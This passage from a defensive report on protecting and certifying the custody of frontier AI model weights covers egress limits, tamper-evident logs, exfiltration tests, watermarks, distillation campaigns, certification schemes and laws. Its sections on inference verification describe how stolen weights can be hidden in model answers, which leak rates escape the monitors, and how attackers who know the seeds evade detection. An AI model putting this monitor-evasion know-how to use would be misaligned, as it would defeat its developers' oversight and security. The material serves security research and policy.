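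An egress limit can therefore protect a model that a developer uses internally, for example for research or safety tests, because relatively little text has to leave. It also suits training, since the only large output that has to leave is the finished model, which staff can carry on an encrypted drive. It offers little protection for a popular chatbot. The drafters have internal use in mind because they expect the most valuable models to be used more for automating AI research than for answering customers.

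Developers can work within a lower output limit by sending less text out of the enclave. One proposal is to remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or to combine many results into a summary. If reasoning made up 90% of the text, removing it would let a developer cut a limit of a million tokens per second to 100,000. Another proposal is for the most capable model to send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

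An auditor would have to check the combined limit on outgoing data across every device that holds the model. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each, cutting the time needed from 579 days to 58. The limit also has to cover links used for backups and maintenance, and it does not stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

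Anthropic described its egress controls as "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. Unlike the draft's hard cap, they work by slowing traffic, which gives the company's security systems more time to notice and block unusual use of bandwidth. Anthropic hopes eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. It also reports that introducing the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. The announcement gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for Anthropic's models.

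### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An auditor who wants to know who read the weights last March depends on the developer's access logs, and a thief with administrator rights may have edited them. Linking the entries with hashes makes such editing detectable:

1. The logging system writes an entry, such as which account read which shard and when.
2. It hashes the entry together with the previous entry's hash, and stores the result.
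3. Every minute, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as the auditor.

If a thief deletes entry 500,000 from a log of a million entries, every later hash fails to match. The thief could recalculate all of them in seconds, but the last one would still differ from the hash the auditor already has. The thief could make undetected changes only to entries from the last minute, which the auditor's hash does not yet cover.

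This protects entries that exist, but it cannot reveal a read that the system never logged. The developer can reduce that risk by having the storage system write an entry before it releases any data, and by comparing records from systems with different administrators. Measuring how much data moved might also reveal an extra copy that a count of registered copies would miss. If 30 servers restarted during a week and each loaded 2 terabytes, the storage system should have sent out 60 terabytes. If network counters show 62, the developer has to explain the extra 2 terabytes.

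Even this comparison would miss a thief who copied the weights from a running server's memory, because the storage system would not have to send them again.

### Trying to steal a dummy file

The second clause of SC-7(10) requires exfiltration tests but lets the organisation decide how often to run them. In each test, authorised people try to get data out, and the developer records whether the limit held and whether staff noticed. The testers should use a dummy file the same size as the model, because a successful test with the real weights would itself create an unauthorised copy.

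Suppose staff catch the testers 20 times out of 20. This sounds conclusive, but a defence that catches only 86% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An auditor could therefore be 95% confident only that the detection rate is at least about 86%. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the developer would need 299 successes in a row, which is probably too many tests to run by hand.

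The result also applies only to attempts like those in the tests. Commercial testers may never try an intelligence agency's methods, so a perfect score against the testers is weak evidence of how the developer would fare against an agency.

### Checking that answers are honest

An attacker who controlled an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. The developer can never close this route completely, because a hosted model has to send answers to its users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting such hidden data by recomputing a sample of the answers on a separate machine.

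The method relies on how a language model writes. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, another machine should pick the same tokens. The check then has four steps:

1. A server outside the attacker's control logs every prompt, answer and seed.
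2. An isolated verification server chooses some of these at random and recomputes them.
3. It estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are larger than rounding can explain.

Recomputing an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verification server already has the full text and can check all the tokens at once. The server also needs to check only a small sample. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million of them. If a random 1% of them carried stolen data, checking about 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the total, would turn up roughly 1,000 that did.

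Rounding is the main difficulty, because it sometimes makes uncompromised machines produce different tokens. In the experiments, it could change about 2% of tokens, so some hidden data could pass as rounding errors. The researchers calculated an upper limit on how much, based on the number of tokens that the check would accept at each point. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the traffic, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

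If the same ratio held for the service in the last row of the table, which sends out about 346 gigabytes a day, half a terabyte would take about 290 days instead of 35 hours. This is an extrapolation, because the tests covered only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Per million tokens checked, the first rate could mean as many as 10,000 false alarms, and the second about 100.

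The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- nobody can change or bypass the log;
- the attacker cannot predict which answers the verification server will check;
- the verification server itself is honest;
- the attacker has no other way out, such as the timing of the answers or a stolen disk.

Rinberg and colleagues present the check as one part of a larger defence. On its own, it detects hidden data but does not block it, though a developer could withhold suspicious answers and regenerate them.

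The same check helps with integrity, because a server running an altered model would produce tokens that the verification server would not. Rinberg and colleagues cite parallel work in which Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly, from 300 tokens, whether a server had rounded a model to four bits. A developer could use such a check to detect a tampered server before its customers did.

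A single odd token proves very little, so the developer also has to decide how to combine evidence over time. If the alarm goes off at the first suspicious token, honest servers will eventually trigger it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead keep a running score. It starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays the same. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. They designed the method to keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

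They tested it on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. The method raised the alarm every time against an attacker who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never on honest traffic. They also turned the 2025 method by Rinberg and colleagues into an alarm that went off at the first token in its most suspicious category. That alarm went off on nearly every honest stream and never detected this attacker. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence over time, so the comparison counts more against that alarm than against their method as a whole.

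An attacker who did know the seeds was harder to catch. On two models, the new method detected every stream once the leak was fast enough, but on the other two it detected almost none within 250 answers. Mismatches were more common on those two even without an attack, so the attacker's stood out less. Both, like Kimi K2, have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, but the researchers warn that four models are too few to show that the design is responsible.

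The fastest leak that mostly escaped detection carried 0.0464 bits per token. At a million tokens per second, leaking half a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 2.7 years, by which time many models will have lost most of their value. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in only about 5,500 tokens, so developers should keep master keys off inference servers even if they check the model's answers.

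The 1% bound also holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to set up the method. A developer that updates its software every week may have to recalibrate just as often.

### Recognising a copy that has leaked

The hash of a suspicious model found on the internet will identify it only if nobody has changed the file. Two other methods work even if the file has been changed.

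Fingerprinting relies on patterns that ordinary training leaves in the weights. Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights, whereas fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. An investigator who has both models' weights can therefore often tell when one model was derived from the other.

Watermarking adds a mark on purpose. For example, a developer could train each recipient's copy to give particular replies to a few secret nonsense prompts. If 20 companies receive the model, each gets its own set. An investigator can then test a suspicious service through its public interface, without the file. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring by coincidence, ten correct replies have a chance of

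(1 ÷ 1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

Technically, this is a harmless backdoor, and it can survive further training for the same reasons a harmful one can. In 2017, Uchida and colleagues put marks directly into the weights of image-recognition networks and could still read them after fine-tuning and after removing 65% of the parameters. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues placed 24,576 secret prompts in one language model and found that marks of this kind persisted through ordinary fine-tuning.

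Marks are less reliable against a thief who tries to remove them. Lukas and colleagues attacked a range of watermarks for image classifiers in 2021 and concluded that none was robust in practice. Two recipients could also compare their copies to find where they differ. A mark is therefore more likely to expose a careless leaker, like the employee who uploaded Mistral's model, than a professional thief.

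Marked copies also create extra work because each has different weights. A developer with 20 marked copies needs 20 manifests instead of one and should test every copy.

Marks can help detect a theft only once someone outside the thief's group can use the stolen model. If a state ran the model on an isolated network, an investigator could not test it with a secret prompt. A developer that searches the internet and finds no marked copies has some evidence that nobody has published its model, but hardly any evidence that nobody has stolen it.

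### How much does silence prove?

Suppose a developer has logs, tests and output checks, and none of them has revealed a theft. How reassuring this is depends on two numbers. One is p, the chance that someone would steal the weights in the period, judged before looking at the evidence. The other is d, the chance that the developer would detect such a theft. If no alarm goes off, the remaining chance of a theft is

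p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd).

Imagine 1,000 developers, each with a 10% chance of theft and a 50% chance of detecting it. Thieves succeed at 100 of them, and 50 of these find out. That leaves 950 developers with no alarm, including 50 that have lost their weights without knowing it:

50 ÷ 950 ≈ 5.3%.

With a detection rate of 90%, only ten of the remaining 910 (1.1%) would have lost their weights. If the rate were 10%, silence would lower the figure only from 10% to 9.1%.

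Prevention can matter more than detection here. If egress limits and other barriers cut the initial chance of theft to 1%, and checks that detect 50% of thefts find nothing, the remaining chance that a theft occurred is about 0.5%. If the initial chance were 10%, the remaining chance would be about 1.1%, even with checks that detect 90% of thefts.

An average detection rate can also be misleading, because finding no evidence of theft mostly rules out the thieves who are easiest to detect. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of theft by criminals, which the developer would detect 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of theft by a state, which it would detect 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 50%, so if the developer detects nothing, the remaining chance of theft is again 5.3%, but nine-tenths of that is the chance of theft by a state.

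The remaining risk also accumulates over time. If a developer has a 10% annual risk of theft and a 90% chance of detecting one, then after a year with no detected theft, there is a 1.1% chance that one went unnoticed. After five such years, assuming the years are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed theft is 5.4%.

Nobody knows precisely how likely a theft is, because so few thefts of frontier weights are public. Exfiltration tests give a rough estimate of the chance that a theft would be detected, at least for the kinds of attack tested. An auditor could reasonably report the remaining chance of an undetected copy under several assumed probabilities of theft, but a single percentage would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

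### Copying the abilities and leaving the file

A competitor can get some of a model's value without access to its weights by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service, and in 2026 US companies and agencies published much evidence that it was happening on a large scale.

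According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

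NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, makes broader accusations. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and puts the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, open-weight models may be close behind closed ones partly because their developers trained them on data from the closed models.

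These accounts come from companies that are losing business and from a government competing with China. Outsiders cannot easily verify how much the answers improved the Chinese models, or whether distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as the agencies claim. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* also notes that many people accuse the US developers of training on others' work without permission.

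None of the evidence for custody would reveal distillation. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would come to

16,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 64 gigabytes,

or about 3% of a 2-terabyte model. Even with a limit of 10,000 tokens per second, they could leave in less than three weeks. They would also pass an output check, because the model really did produce them. The access logs for the weights would show nothing unusual.

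Developers have to look for suspicious customers instead. Anthropic found the campaigns through patterns such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend monitoring such patterns, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers could conflict with integrity, because a wrongly suspected customer would get altered answers without knowing it, and an output check would flag those answers unless the verification server took the alterations into account.

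The most valuable data is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that tried to extract this reasoning by manipulating the model. The people behind it did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims that new defences have cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. These defences include preventing reasoning from being moved between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans on tens of thousands of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the company's false-positive rate as less than 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Clubic's *Anthropic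 pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, including some from legitimate users. The figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company says it does not know how long the defences will work.

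## Who could certify the custody of weights, and what do laws require?

As far as is publicly known, nobody has certified a frontier model's weights, or a site that holds them, under the Common Criteria or a comparable life-cycle standard, though developers hold other security certificates. Laws in the EU and some US states now address the protection of weights, but few require an independent check.

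### What developers hold now

A product's name does not reliably show what evaluators examined. In June 2024, Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, the official international list, included a storage drive called "X-PHY AI Cyber Secure SSD", certified at EAL2 with flaw remediation added. The name does not show that anyone evaluated an AI model. In March 2025, the Swedish company Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for its latest "AI-powered" firewall software. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functionality was not part of the security target.

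AI developers more often hold one or more of the following, which concern how a company manages its affairs:

| Document | Who issues it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | A system for managing information security risks, within a scope that the company defines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | A system for managing the development and use of AI, including its effects on people |
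| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | Controls for security and, if the company chooses, confidentiality and other topics |

Anthropic, for example, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In a SOC 2 report, accountants give an opinion on controls that the company has described, so the report is not strictly a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

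These documents are useful evidence of ordinary good practice, but a customer has to check their scope. If a SOC 2 report covers only the service that customers use, the auditor may have tested access to the inference servers without looking at the training cluster and its checkpoints. None of the three standards requires a developer to account for every copy of its weights or defines a level of security against state attackers.

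Developers' own policies also draw on different standards. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to a mix of sources, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's SP 800-53 and RAND's own report on weights. Two companies could therefore both follow their own policies and still protect their weights very differently.

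### National schemes and the limits of mutual recognition

National Common Criteria schemes are the obvious candidates to certify custody, because they already supervise laboratories that inspect development sites. But the US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), accepts only products that conform to an approved protection profile, and none exists for the custody of weights. A US developer would have to help write one or use another country's scheme.

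A foreign certificate might then count for less in the US. According to the Common Criteria Portal, members of the international recognition arrangement recognise certificates up to EAL2, plus flaw remediation. They treat a higher certificate as equivalent to EAL2 unless it follows a collaborative protection profile developed by an international technical community, in which case recognition can extend to EAL4.

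This limit affects custody claims more than most other security claims, because development security first appears at EAL3. Suppose a German laboratory evaluated a system for guarding weights at EAL4 and spent a week inspecting the data centre. Without a collaborative profile, other countries in the arrangement would only have to recognise the EAL2 part, which does not include that inspection. A customer abroad could still read the full certification report and rely on it, but the customer's government would not have to.

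Some components of a weight enclave would be much easier to certify. The 2024 list includes the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, from the Dutch company Fox-IT, at EAL7 with additions. A data diode passes data in only one direction, so a developer could use one to bring training data into an enclave without opening a way out. The diode's certificate would give no assurance about other routes out of the enclave.

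Certification bodies are also working out how to evaluate products that contain AI. The programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), held in Rome in September and October 2026, included several sessions on this. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI started a working group with French laboratories in 2025. The group has developed general methods based on the Common Criteria and now wants international approval for them. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular profile for machine-learning systems, with conventional penetration tests that focus on assets specific to AI. Weights could reasonably be one of those assets.

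ISO/IEC 26160 may be the international project most relevant to custody. ISO describes it as adding AI-specific notes to the assurance requirements and to evaluators' tasks. Those requirements include the life-cycle class, so the notes could explain how to treat checkpoints or training data. But the project is still a draft, and its description refers to AI functionality in general. The Japan AI Safety Institute finds that conformity assessment for AI needs evaluation methods for a wide range of targets.

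### The European scheme

The EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", differ mainly in how strong an attacker the penetration tests simulate. Every member state recognises EUCC certificates, and the EAL2 limit does not apply between them. A German inspection of a data centre would therefore also be accepted in France.

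EUCC also requires certificate holders to look for and handle vulnerabilities after certification. This ongoing duty suits weights better than a one-off evaluation. But EUCC certifies products, so a developer would have to present its system for guarding weights as a product with a clear boundary, even if it never planned to sell the system.

### Criteria from NIST and ETSI

A certifier needs criteria, and two public projects could supply some of them. In one, NIST is developing overlays of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, for AI systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use, so that organisations don't each have to do this themselves. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed four overlays for organisations that use or adapt AI, including AI agents, and one for AI developers. Controls on weights would fit most naturally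 in the developer overlay. Assessors could use an overlay to decide what to check, but it would not establish a certificate or a body to issue one.

ETSI is further along, having published a full European Standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles across five stages, from design to end of life, and the last stage includes disposing of models securely. This could close the gap left by a life-cycle model that stops at release. But the standard is a baseline for all kinds of AI systems, so a small company with a customer-service chatbot should be able to meet it. A developer that met it might still be an easy target for a state.

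### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health care

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in several industries to learn what makes companies comply, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

Nuclear regulation gives the authorities the most leverage. A company cannot operate a plant without a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. Operators must report performance figures and any events that could threaten security, and the regulator concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems.

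The chemical programme, which began after the attacks of September 2001, applied only to facilities with certain quantities of dangerous substances. It set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and let each facility choose how to meet them, subject to official review. This flexibility would suit AI developers, whose clusters vary widely. But the government did not update the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules because the programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

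US health care regulators have had too little capacity to check that organisations protect patient data. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. For years, it relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards.

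Defence contractors also vouched for their own security, and audits in 2019 found that some had not introduced required measures such as multifactor authentication. The Department of Defense now requires independent assessments for many contracts. These cases are strong evidence against relying on AI developers' own statements about custody, particularly because a missing login control is easier to notice than an extra copy of a model's weights.

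Independent checks can also fail. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, and companies obtained certificates despite serious weaknesses. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US government use, fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not authorised.

Mitch and colleagues then rated four ways to govern the security of AI developers:

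| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for government use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The researchers had little data on how secure the regulated companies were, and could not say which approach gives the best security. They recommend basing the choice on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier models to be.

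Custody is one of the clearer cases for mandatory certification, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people who never bought the model. A shortage of inspectors like the one in health care is also less of a concern. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so even 60 inspectors would be about five per company. It would probably be harder to find inspectors who understand both AI clusters and state espionage.

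An industry consortium could start sooner because it would not need a new law. But its members would have an incentive to keep the requirements easy to meet, and a developer that disliked an audit could leave. A government body could use intelligence about real attackers and have its own specialists try to break in. Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration tests in the mandatory approach, and also suggest giving developers more access to government testers under self-regulation.

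### What the laws demand

Laws can require developers to protect their weights, disclose how they do so, or let an independent party verify it. Most current rules require either protection or disclosure.

| Rule | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Measures |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Published July 2025 | Measures and disclosure to the authorities |
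| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Public disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent proof |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its recitals, which explain the articles, mention model theft and securing weights. The Act does not define "adequate", so a developer at SL2 and one at SL4 could both claim to comply.

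The Code of Practice is more specific. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing the Code, and that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must also define the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The Code calls for encryption, controls on copying, and a secure register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored, which is close to the custody register that configuration management lacks. The protection must last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt, which fits the argument that old weights need less protection.

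The Code mentions independent security reviews but does not generally require a custody certificate. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026, and made information requests that month. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, so a request has more force than a voluntary questionnaire, but the answers still come from the developer. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, though the Act does not schedule regular inspections of the places where weights are kept.

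#### California

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both integrity and custody. Developers must also follow their framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A vague commitment also carries less legal risk for the developer than a precise one, because it is harder to break.

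Under the law's incident-reporting rules, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had misused the model might therefore not have to report it under that provision, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

Two other California bills deal with certifiers and auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. Under the original bill, certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That would have given them a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it does not itself require an audit of anyone's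 weights.

#### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. As in California, the public will see a developer's own account of its security, without independent certification.

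Illinois' SB 315 goes further by providing for independent audits from 2028. How much these audits help verify custody will depend on how they are conducted. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its published framework just by reading documents and interviewing staff. Checking custody would also require testing access controls and trying to remove a dummy file. If the framework contains few commitments about weights, even a flawless audit against it would provide little evidence about their custody.

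On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still lead companies to hire outside auditors sooner than state laws would, but a company could choose an auditor with no experience guarding weights.

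### Can certification keep up?

The main practical objection to certification is that it is slow. An evaluation under the US scheme may take up to 180 days, in which time a developer with a new release every four weeks could issue six more. Evaluations at higher assurance levels can take longer. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that an EAL4 evaluation could take up to two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those figures are old, but the complaint persists. A workshop description in the ICCC programme said that, for many developers, certification is "where good products go to slow down", although the organisers were advertising help with the problem and so had some interest in emphasising it.

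Ordinary software companies already struggle with this. According to the 2024 list, Microsoft obtained a certificate for one version of SQL Server 2022 in September 2023 and for another in May 2024. The AI developer would have released eight new sets of weights in those eight months.

Money is a smaller obstacle. If each evaluation cost $500,000, certifying 13 releases a year would cost $6.5 million. A developer that spends $78 million on a single training run could afford this, but a small company that fine-tunes open-weight models could not.

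Some schemes fix the length of an evaluation in advance. France's CSPN certification gives evaluators roughly 25 working days over about two months, and Germany's BSI also has a fixed-time scheme. These evaluations suit products with modest security claims. Even after a two-month evaluation, the certificate would be two releases behind, and 25 days would hardly be enough to inspect several data centres.

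AI may also make evaluations harder. In ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), Italian certification officials warn that manufacturers are using AI to develop products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation.

### Certifying what changes slowly

The best reply to this objection is to certify the system that guards the weights, and treat the weights as data inside it. The target of evaluation could consist of the encrypted storage, the key service and the hardware that enforces the egress limit. New weights would leave all of these unchanged, so they would not require a new certificate. The developer would still have to add each release's manifest to its records, so that an auditor could confirm that the system was guarding the right files.

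Site certificates work in a similar way and already exist for chip factories. Evaluators are still working out how to apply them to modern software development. The ICCC programme included one session on reusing site evaluations and another on certifying modern development environments.

The guarding system will change too, though less often than the model. Under Common Criteria schemes, the developer describes each change and analyses its effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. A major change requires another evaluation. Replacing a failed disk with an identical one would probably be a minor change, but moving the key service to a rented data centre would be a major one, even if its code stayed the same.

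An extension to the Common Criteria lets evaluators examine in advance how a developer prepares and releases patches. The German firewall genuscreen 8.0 has a 2023 certificate that includes this patch-management component. For a system that guards weights, evaluators could check that two people approve every patch, that staff test the egress limit afterwards and that the developer can reverse a faulty update. The developer could then fix an urgent flaw without waiting for a laboratory. Otherwise, it might have to give up its certification to patch the flaw promptly.

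Certificates also need an expiry date that reflects how quickly a site changes. Internationally recognised certificates normally stay on the official list for five years, although two US entries on the 2024 list had two-year terms. Some of today's leading developers have offered ChatGPT-like services to the public for less than five years.

Monitoring could cover the time between audits. If an auditor visits once a year and someone disables an egress limit the next day, the failure could last 364 days. A device that reports the limit's status to the auditor every hour would reveal the change within an hour. FedRAMP already uses regular vulnerability scans in this way. But an automatic check can miss a weakness, as the payment card scanners did, and it will then keep missing it every time it runs. Auditors would still have to test the monitoring, ideally by disabling a limit without telling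 the staff who watch the alerts.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to fail that developer. This incentive would be stronger in the market for custody audits because there would be few clients. If an audit firm had five frontier developers as equal clients, losing one would cost it 20% of its income from this work. A developer could also hint that it might choose a more lenient firm next year.

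A second conflict arises when auditors advise the companies they audit. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in several industries help companies understand the rules and close gaps in their security. This is useful, but an auditor who recommended a particular key service is badly placed to judge it a year later. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certification bodies, therefore bars these bodies from consulting for the companies they certify. The certification body's review of the laboratory's work is another safeguard, but the sponsor still usually pays the laboratory.

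A law could make auditors' pay depend less on what they find. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each auditor and replace it every few years. A new team, though, needs time to understand a complicated cluster and may miss what an experienced one would notice. Government inspectors do not depend on developers' fees, but they can have other conflicts of interest. Officials may be reluctant to announce that a developer cannot protect its weights if the government relies on that developer's model for military work or wants its national companies to beat foreign competitors.

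### Auditors as a security risk

An audit gives more people access to sensitive information. To judge custody properly, auditors need to know where the copies of the weights are, who can reach them and which defences failed their tests. Together, these details would be very useful to a thief. A firm that audited five developers would hold these details for all five, and a spy might find it easier to get a job there than at any of the developers.

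The laboratories and certification bodies therefore need protection as well. If a developer must withstand a state attacker, it makes little sense to store a list of its weaknesses on an ordinary office network. A Dutch certification auditor raised this need at ICCC, in a session on whether the Common Criteria could show that these organisations' security measures are sufficient.

Auditors can do most of their work without being able to copy the weights. They can use a dummy file in exfiltration tests, read detailed logs only on machines at the developer's site, and watch the developer's staff calculate hashes. The public report can leave out unresolved weaknesses, while the certification body sees them in a secure room. But these restrictions must not let the developer choose all the evidence. Auditors who never touch the storage system, and see only the servers that staff have prepared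 for the visit, could easily miss a copy on a server they weren't shown. Auditors should choose the servers themselves, at short notice, and have the developer's staff carry out each check in front of them.
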